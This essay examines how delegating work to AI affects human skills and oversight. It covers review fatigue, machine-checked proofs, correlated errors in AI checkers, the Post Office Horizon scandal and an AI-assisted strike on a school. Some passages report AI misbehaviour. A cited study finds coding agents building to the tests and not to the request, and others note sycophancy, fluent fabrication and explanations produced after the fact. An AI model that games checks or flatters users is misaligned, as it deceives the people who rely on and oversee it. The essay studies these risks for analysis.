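In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where heavy calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back. Calculators did little harm partly because schools kept teaching arithmetic, so they are a good precedent for adding AI to lessons but not for replacing lessons with it.

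Critics usually attack the third step. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that language models err more often than calculators and affect more abilities. They also note that people need some of these abilities, such as critical thinking, to evaluate information of any kind. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that a student with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply and whether the result makes sense, but she can skip both decisions by pasting the whole problem into a chatbot.

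These replies don't apply to every use of AI. A historian who asks AI to format 200 footnotes in a journal's style is using it much like a calculator. The point about reliability also gets weaker as AI improves. If AI's unreliability were the only reason to keep a skill, people could stop learning it once AI did it well enough.

Kai Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, tries to answer the calculator argument without assuming that AI makes mistakes. He imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has set its goals, and asks what people would still need to learn. Some tasks would disappear, as using logarithm tables has. Some skills would survive in a reduced form, since a doctor who never calculates a dose by hand still needs to notice when one is implausibly high. But Yao denies that an exercise is pointless just because AI can produce the result.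 A student may write an essay on the causes of a war mainly to learn what counts as evidence, and she doesn't learn this by getting the essay from an AI.

Yao is right that the result of an exercise is often not its purpose, but people can defend almost any exercise this way. Schools once justified Latin as training for the mind. When the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this in the 1920s, he found that Latin improved pupils' general reasoning little more than other subjects did. Teachers who say that writing essays by hand teaches judgement should therefore be able to show that it does.

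The treasurer can use these arguments to decide which skills to keep. She can safely forget how to add up long columns, since software does it reliably and she can compare the total with the bank's. She has more reason to keep deciding whether gifts are restricted. The agent may get this wrong, she couldn't catch the mistake from a bank statement, and she learned what donors expect by making these decisions herself.

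How quickly she would need the skill also matters. A pilot whose instruments fail may have only seconds to act, but the treasurer could take a week to relearn how to prepare a quarterly report, or pay an accountant to do it. A society can let most people forget a skill if enough specialists keep it and others can reach them in time. Some skills also matter to people for their own sake. Someone who loves drawing loses something if she gives it up, however good the AI's pictures are.

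### When fewer errors come with a weaker reviewer

A person can lose a skill and still get better results, because the AI may improve faster than she gets worse. Suppose a firm's AI agent makes 1,000 entries a month in the accounts, and an employee reviews them. At first 20 are wrong and she catches 12, leaving 8 errors. Some years later the AI is better and only 5 are wrong, but she is out of practice and catches 1, leaving 4.

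| | Wrong entries | She catches | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| After the AI improves | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 |
| If the errors return | 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 |

In an ordinary month the firm is better off than before, since only 4 errors slip through instead of 8. But if the AI goes back to making 20 errors, perhaps because its maker replaces the model or the tax rules change, 16 will slip through, twice as many as before.

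If the AI makes e wrong entries a month and the reviewer catches a share c of them, e × (1 − c) errors slip through. With c at 20%, the firm does better than its original 8 errors a month as long as the AI makes fewer than 10. Occasional bad months wouldn't change this on average. If the AI makes 20 errors in a fraction f of months and 5 in the rest, an average of 4 + 12f errors slip through each month, which is more than 8 only if f is above one third.

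The firm would therefore often be right to accept the bargain, though it might not be if errors do more damage when they happen at the same time. An accounts department can correct 4 scattered mistakes a month, but 16 mistakes about the same new tax could lead to a fine. At a hospital or an airline, one very bad month could do more harm than years of slightly better months would prevent.

The firm may also not know how weak its reviewer has become. With only 5 errors a month, even if she still had a 60% chance of catching each one, she would catch one or none by bad luck in about 9% of months. The firm can also count only the errors that somebody eventually finds.

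Some of the reviewer's decline may be temporary, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the reviewer misses errors partly because they have become rare, she may improve once they are common again and miss fewer than 16.

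### Practising without the tool

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She noted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Airlines use both methods, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Casner's results suggest that this may train the wrong skill. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map display gets better at flying by hand, which pilots seem to retain anyway, but doesn't practise keeping track of where the plane is.

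The Polish doctors worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after the software arrived. If the software did make them worse, regular unaided work didn't protect them. They may have needed a reason to concentrate when working without AI, such as seeing their own detection rates.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. In the second of three rounds, some people could buy hints from a simulated AI, each revealing one object's place. People bought about twice as many hints when they were cheap as when they were expensive. Between the first and last rounds, people without hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. Chance could explain these differences.

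The number of hints people bought did not predict how much they improved, once the researchers accounted for initial ability and time spent working alone. People who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. They may have been keener learners to begin with, but the result fits what Shen and Tamkin saw, since programmers who asked only about concepts also had to solve the problem themselves.

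Tools can require some of this effort by withholding answers. GPT Tutor, which withheld them, did not harm learning as GPT Base did, and this is the best evidence that design matters. But although its pupils did more than twice as well in practice as pupils with textbooks, they did no better in the exam, so the experiment gives no sign that the tutor helped them learn.

People can also get round such a tool by opening an ordinary chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning in the next pilot, about 25% still did. Schools and employers therefore need some supervised tests to find out what people can do alone. Song Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) linked 10,419 users of a programming practice site to two international contests that ban AI and watch entrants in person. The results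 are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI to help them practise but not those who use it instead of practising.

The treasurer could practise by deciding how to handle ten donations each month before she looks at what the agent did. This would take perhaps half an hour and give her the feedback that support workers get from customers. Where her decision differs from the agent's, she could ask the donor.

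## Whether people can judge work they could not do themselves

The treasurer can compare her decision about a donation with the agent's only while she is still able to make one. Many warnings about AI rely on an argument that generalises her case:

1. People need the skill of doing a task to evaluate how someone else has done it.
2. People who delegate a task lose that skill, or never acquire it.
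3. So people who delegate a task lose the ability to evaluate it.

The second premise is true of some people and some tasks, and the evidence for it is stronger for learners than for experts. People constantly judge work they could never do, although the first premise sounds like common sense. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) applies the first premise to spreadsheets, arguing that people need expertise to tell whether an AI has built a sound one, that they get this expertise from the hard work of building their own, and that a beginner may have to take the result on trust.

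### When checking is easier than doing

Someone who can't cook can still tell that her soup is too salty. She is a good judge of the soup because its purpose is to please her, but she can't easily tell whether the kitchen left the chicken out all afternoon, which is why cities send inspectors to restaurants.

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. A difficult sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a person who knows no solving techniques can check a finished one. She checks that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. She also checks that the printed clues are still in place, because a correctly filled grid could be the solution to a different puzzle.

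Checking the factors of a number is easier than finding them. Someone factorising 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows as the numbers get larger. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said later that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", whereas anyone in the audience who could do long multiplication could check them that afternoon.

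The first premise is therefore false as a general claim. In the sudoku and in Cole's problem, people had agreed beforehand what would count as success, and they could check the answer against that standard with a short procedure.

### Work with no quick check

Essays, business strategies and medical diagnoses have no such procedure. Even the outcome may not show whether the work was good. A company's profits may rise after it adopts a new strategy, but they might have risen faster under another one. A patient with a cough may recover after taking antibiotics for an infection that would have cleared up anyway.

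Omissions are particularly hard to notice. A reader can look up the dates in an essay about the causes of a war, but she won't notice that the essay ignores a failed harvest that most historians think important unless she already knows about it.

Bad writing used to give readers some warning that a writer didn't understand a subject, since such writers are often vague or misuse terms. Language models, however, write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that models are persuasive partly because they produce coherent, authoritative text even when they make things up. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

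But people can judge even work like this without being able to do it. Many good film critics couldn't direct a film, and many editors couldn't write a novel, but they have seen or read hundreds of examples and argued about them with others who had. A weaker version of the premise therefore seems right: to judge work that has no quick check, a person needs to know the subject well, and doing the work is a common way to learn it but not the only one. The knowledge also has to be fairly specific. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced programmers rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their expertise, such as in a programming language new to them.

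On this weaker version, someone who stops doing a task can still judge it if she keeps studying good and bad examples and finding out which were which. Few people who delegate a task to save time will spend that time studying examples.

### How a novice can choose between experts

A person who doesn't know the subject can try to judge the expert instead of the work. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded in the 1980s that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees, arguing that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have her own reasons for thinking the expert's are good.

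Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she trusts. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- what qualified people think of them, including any credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

The novice can't directly assess most of what the experts say. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, and the ones she can assess exoteric. But she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, since lawyers coach witnesses to give them. Both signs are nearly useless with an AI, because a chatbot can smoothly answer every objection to either side of a question. The reasoning it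 displays may not help either, since Marchal and colleagues warn that this can be a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached. The novice can still check the exoteric parts, such as whether a rule that the AI quotes exists.

Goldman shows that agreement among experts can add nothing to the opinion of one. Suppose the treasurer thinks a gift is as likely to be restricted as not, and asks a lawyer who gets such questions right 80% of the time. The lawyer says it is restricted. He is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false (0.8 / 0.2), so the odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If an equally good lawyer studies the question independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second lawyer repeats whatever the first one says, he would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, no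 matter how many other lawyers do the same. In general, a second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

AI models are only partly independent of one another, which puts them somewhere between independent experts and followers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so if the models were accurate or came from the same developer. Asking three chatbots is therefore better than asking one, but three matching answers deserve less weight than three independent opinions. Marchal and colleagues add that AI agents could fill the web with material that seems to come from separate sources, which would make agreement there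 less informative too.

Credentials show that established experts have examined someone and found her competent. An AI's nearest equivalent is its scores on standard tests. Because an AI's abilities are uneven, a novice can infer less from these scores than from a person's exam results. Marchal and colleagues say that most tests of factual accuracy consist of narrow questions from fixed collections, and they want developers to show that a system meets an agreed standard in each field before people rely on it there.

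Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no financial interests of its own, but its maker may profit from some answers more than others. Models also tend to agree with their users, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people trust such models more. A user is unlikely to notice a bias towards what she already thinks. Switching to another company's model may not help if that company also trains its models to please users. Goldman similarly argues that an outsider can hardly detect a bias shared by a whole profession of human experts.

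Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. He points out that a novice can score some predictions without being an expert, because a statement that only experts can assess (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who couldn't have said how to fix an air conditioner can tell that it now works. If a person keeps getting such things right in advance, a novice can conclude that this person knows something others don't. Often, though, the novice has no access to the record. A juror, for example, can't investigate how often an expert witness has been right.

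An AI can be easier to judge than a person because it can be tested more often. The treasurer could give her agent 50 old donations whose donors have since explained what they meant. Few accountants would agree to take such a test every month. An agent that was wrong 6% of the time would get all 50 right only about once in 22 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that its error rate is below 6%. She would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and she would learn little from it about kinds of gift that weren't among the 50.

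Marchal and colleagues propose that AI systems state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. This would let people check some claims that they could not otherwise judge. If the agent records the garden donation as restricted, and adds that this would be wrong if the donor meant the note only as a suggestion, the treasurer knows to ask the donor what he meant. But a company has no similar question it could ask to find out whether another strategy would have worked better.

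### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of the first premise. AI systems have proved major theorems that few people could have proved, and few people understand the proofs. Yet mathematicians can be sure that many of these proofs are correct, because proof checkers such as Lean verify them.

To use Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones, or from a short list of basic assumptions, by fixed rules of logic. If there is a gap, Lean rejects the proof. People don't need to trust the proof's author or follow the proof's ideas, but they do have to trust the core program, which is short enough for specialists to examine and stays the same from one proof to the next. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof uses, so people can check whether someone has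 added an extra one.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If someone entered it into Lean but forgot the word "positive", an AI could disprove the resulting statement in one line, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the AI would have disproved a different statement from Fermat's.

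The opposite mistake is to assume something impossible. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such numbers. A long formal theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its assumptions, and people may not notice. Some of Lean's conventions can mislead people too, such as its standard library's rule that dividing a number by zero gives zero.

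A mathematician who reads the statement to catch such mistakes doesn't need to find the proof, or even follow it. The proof may run to hundreds of pages when the statement takes up only one. But she does need to know the definitions well enough to notice a zero that shouldn't be there. This fits the weaker version of the premise, because checking the statement takes real knowledge of the subject, but much less than producing the proof.

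People must also judge whether a result matters. Lean accepts 8,051 = 83 × 97 just as it accepts a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for a century, and a computer can produce endless true statements.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration published in September 2026 by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss the idea for years and simplify it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies' race to solve problems will produce answers faster than mathematicians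 can work through them in this way. They also point out that supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, has a story that illustrates this last point. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

| | |
|---|---|
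| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the numbers always end up constant, and that for nth powers the constant is 1 × 2 × … × n. This got him no closer to a proof. But when his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to making understanding the goal for all mathematicians. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, try to understand in order to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both.

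Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen), goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages by many people, more than any one person can absorb. He thinks building on a machine-checked proof is no different, and that having to interpret AI proofs may make mathematicians think harder about what is worth understanding. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but notes that for decades universities have rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing what the profession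 asked for.

Timothy Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. But somebody understood each part of the proof classifying the finite simple groups, and those people had learned by working on problems. Nguyen expects a "village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces. If students stop working on hard problems because an AI can solve them in an afternoon, it is unclear where the village's next generation will come from. Future mathematicians may learn by studying AI proofs instead, as critics learn from films, but it is too early to know.

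The medallists expect the same difficulty in other professions. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) shares some of their unease in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*. He thinks fewer economists may carry the subject's basic ways of thinking in their heads once they can get the right answer from an AI. He finds this disturbing, but still expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits, many of which economists can't yet foresee.

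### How oversight wears people down

Most AI work can't be checked by a tool like Lean, so a person has to review it, and even someone able to judge the work may stop reviewing it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. The overseer has to keep track of the agent's goal, what it has done and what might follow, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. She is usually also the user and wants the job finished. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, she loses practice as she has to step in less often.

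Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write summaries like that. Errors are harder to see in those summaries, so people approve even more. They present this as a risk and give no measurements of how often it happens.

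The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" covers both tiredness and loss of skill. There is good evidence that oversight tires reviewers, but they recover after a break. The evidence cited for lasting loss of skill among experts is the Polish colonoscopy study, but the doctors in it may only have been looking less carefully.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four shortcuts that developers take when they review agents' code. In one, developers assume that the agent followed its plan, and check the plan instead of the code. They often help write the plan, so they already know it well. They also tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and use failed tests to decide which parts to read.

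These shortcuts are sensible if agents follow their plans and the tests cover everything that matters. *Building to the Test* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the tests do. The researchers gave coding agents a working data table and asked them to rebuild it in a different web framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. They then ran 222 tests on a demonstration page that used the library. Agents could learn the names of the tests they failed but not how the tests worked. The researchers also audited the library itself, since a demonstration can work even if the code behind it is poor. They conclude that coding agents deliver what people check instead of what people ask for.

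Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty remedies. Some make people think before they approve, for instance by having them record their own view first or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Others reduce the number of decisions by letting an agent finish a whole unit of work before anyone reviews it. Employers could also schedule breaks, move people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving.

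One of the most useful proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. It would help the firm whose accounts reviewer had dropped from catching 60% of errors to catching 20%. With only five real errors a month, the firm could hardly detect the drop. If it planted 20 more, she would catch about 12 of them at her old standard and about 4 at her new one. Seeing errors more often should also help her notice the real ones. However, somebody has to remove the planted errors afterwards, and they may be easier to spot than real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores.

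Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. This reply is only partly convincing. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent do seem to change how they supervise it, though nobody knows whether they catch more mistakes.

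Mitchell and colleagues agree with critics that better explanations and records would help, but these wouldn't solve the problem. A tired person won't read a longer explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead her. Better software also can't give her a break or a colleague to share the work.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. The reply is that nobody has shown this will happen, and that developers who train systems on people's approval can't count on it happening if the people approving are worn out. This is a good reason to keep overseers for now, but it doesn't show that every task will always need one, since people already leave proof checking to Lean.

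### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI doesn't get tired, and it can read every entry in the accounts cheaply. It can also reduce a human reviewer's work by passing on only the entries it flags as doubtful. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first AI.

Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong entries a month, and each checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If the checkers err independently of the agent and of each other, together they catch nearly all the errors. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that every model shares, such as treating donors' notes as suggestions, the checkers miss all 10 of those.

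| | Errors left if mistakes are independent | Errors left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | 20 |
| One checker | 4 | 12 |
| Two checkers | 0.8 | 10.4 |

When the models share errors, the first checker still removes 8 mistakes, which may well make it worth using. The second removes fewer than 2. All the models agree on most of the remaining errors, so the treasurer gets no warning about them.

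A better checker, or a different kind, may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" at grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more effort spent on each judgement. Both kinds tended to give lower grades than human raters. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from similar training, from reading the criteria too literally, or from disagreement among the human raters, in which case some of the "errors" may not have been errors.

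A second AI is also a delegate, and somebody has to tell it what counts as a mistake. If the treasurer asks it to confirm that the ledger matches the bank statement, it will pass a restricted gift recorded under the wrong heading. The trustees may hear that an AI checks the books and assume that it checks restricted gifts too, though nobody asked it to. If the treasurer can't evaluate the accounts, she may not be able to evaluate the second AI's report on them either, and adding a third AI to check the second would leave her with the same problem.

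She can get out of this regress by testing the checker, which is easier than understanding it. She could put ten wrong entries into a copy of the accounts and see how many it finds. To choose them, she would have to know ten ways a charity's books can go wrong.

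## Whether delegated work can be redirected or taken back

Suppose the treasurer plants ten wrong entries in a copy of the accounts, and the AI that checks her books misses four of them. She learns that it probably missed some of last year's real mistakes too, but this helps only if she can still do something about them. She may find that nobody can undo what the AI did, that it works faster than she can review, that nobody is left who could do the work instead, or that the charity would lose out to others if it stopped delegating.

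### Four obstacles

Most bookkeeping is reversible in Tomašev and colleagues' sense, since people can correct an entry, but disclosing information is not. Suppose a donor gives £1,000 on condition of anonymity, and the agent thanks him by name in the newsletter. The treasurer can delete the newsletter from the charity's website but not from 400 inboxes. She can only control an action like this before it happens, so the useful protection is to delay it. If the agent's messages don't go out until nine the next morning, she has the evening to stop one.

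The agent can work too fast for her to correct it in time, even when each action is easy to undo. If it relabels 300 old transactions in an afternoon and she needs two minutes to check each one, the review will take her ten hours. Meanwhile, the agent uses the new labels in the quarterly report, and a trustee copies a figure from the report into a grant application, which won't change when she corrects the labels. She could have the agent pause for her review after every 30 changes, but she would lose some of the time she hoped to save.

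Cancelling the agent takes a minute, but somebody then has to keep the books. If the treasurer no longer can, she might hire a bookkeeper, but he would find no record of why the agent treated one gift as restricted and a similar one as general. He might need months to work it out, with the year-end accounts due in the meantime. She could find out how difficult this would be by keeping the books without the agent for one month a year.

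Competition can stop a treasurer from taking work back from an AI agent, even if she could easily return to her spreadsheet. Suppose ten local charities apply to a fund that awards ten grants a year, chosen more or less at random from the sound applications. Each charity has time to write six applications by hand, but an agent can write 60.

| | Her applications | Applications from each of the other nine | Grants she can expect |
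|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes by hand | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Only she uses an agent | 60 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Everyone uses an agent | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Only she writes by hand | 6 | 60 | 0.1 |

Once all ten charities use agents, they win no more than they did at the start, and the fund has 600 applications to read instead of 60. But a charity that goes back to writing by hand loses almost all its funding. As with Illich's radical monopoly, the other charities' choices have taken away its option to work without an agent. The fund could restore that option by accepting only six applications from each charity, but the charity can't restore it alone.

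### Horizon and the Post Office

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. Self-employed managers called sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and if the branch had less, the Post Office usually made the sub-postmaster pay the difference. Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many sub-postmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting.

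A sub-postmaster who doubted the figures could do very little about them. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, and she had to accept the figure before her branch could start the next accounting period. If she declared that the cash was there so that she could keep the branch open while she looked for the mistake, she had committed false accounting. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu's engineers could change a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself, though it was the supposed victim.

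Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge found against him and ordered him to pay costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

English law made computer evidence even harder to challenge in criminal cases. Under a 1984 act, anyone who relied on such evidence had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it was working properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

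Defendants can rebut the presumption, and Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the threshold as low in principle. Once there is some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But the evidence was in Fujitsu's records, and a sub-postmaster who couldn't point to a specific fault had trouble persuading a court that she needed to see them. Solicitors Journal adds that a challenge was very expensive and that judges, lawyers and defendants all lacked technical knowledge. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, questioned Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010. Her expert never received many of the records he asked for, and the jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when she went to prison.

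The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. People at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about bugs that they did not disclose, and Fujitsu employees gave evidence that Horizon was sound. A court might well have accepted their word even under the old rule. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debates how someone can contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it, and changing the burden of proof doesn't fully answer her question.

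Reform has been slow. The UK government asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which was open for responses from January to April that year. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back the 1984 rule. A month later she offered a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged. This would have dealt with the main practical objection, that nearly all evidence now passes through a computer and proving every computer reliable would clog the courts. She withdrew the milder version, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, expected her to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also read out parts of a letter in which the minister said that prosecutors in France must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered,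 and that German systems must pass formal tests before anyone relies on their output. UK Parliament records that the bill became law on 8 May 2026. It did not include Chakrabarti's amendment.

A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once. That cleared people's names but could not restore the marriages they had lost or the years they had spent in prison. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Older cases involve Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the woman it concerned had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

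### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. AP (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 100 children, and estimates of the total death toll range from about 150 to 175. The school shared a block with buildings of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' navy, according to Just Security.

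American forces used Maven, the military system that Boyd criticised for reducing its operators to button-pushers, to help choose targets. According to senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

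That pace doesn't prove that nobody checked. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for 63 people, and military planners prepare many targets before a war starts. The information the reviewers had matters more. Particle News, a news aggregator, cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, though it had been a school since at least 2016. A reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with that database would have found that they agreed, but might have noticed a playground in a recent photograph.

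Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Military Times reports that former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

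Other accounts give AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also said that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report and adds that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. If so, some of the people who might have caught the mistake had already left.

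These accounts can all be true, since some people may forget to update a record, a machine may base a recommendation on it, and another person may approve that recommendation. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders can't tell what the person who approved the strike saw, how long he had, or whether a slower review would have found the error. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

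### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that break the link between the person a decision affects and anyone who could change it. A passenger whose airline has given away her seat can complain to the man at the gate, but he is following a policy he can't change, and the people who wrote it will never hear her. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

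Such arrangements can do good. No one gains by bribing or threatening a nurse who can't move a patient up the waiting list for a kidney, and large organisations couldn't work if every clerk could reopen every rule. The arrangements do harm when people who notice a mistake have no other way to report it to someone who can correct it.

The Post Office's helpline had this defect, because its staff could not change the figures or, apparently, get anyone else to investigate them. But Davies's idea explains only part of the scandal, since some managers and engineers did hear about the bugs and kept quiet, which is ordinary wrongdoing. His idea fits Minab better, on what is publicly known. The commander can point to the person who approved the strike, that person can point to the database, and the software's maker can say that the program worked as intended. The parents still have no one who will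 answer for the strike, even though each of these accounts may be right.

People can also get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. In the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but she wasn't the one who had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. The sub-postmasters are a clearer case, since they went to prison over software they weren't allowed to inspect.

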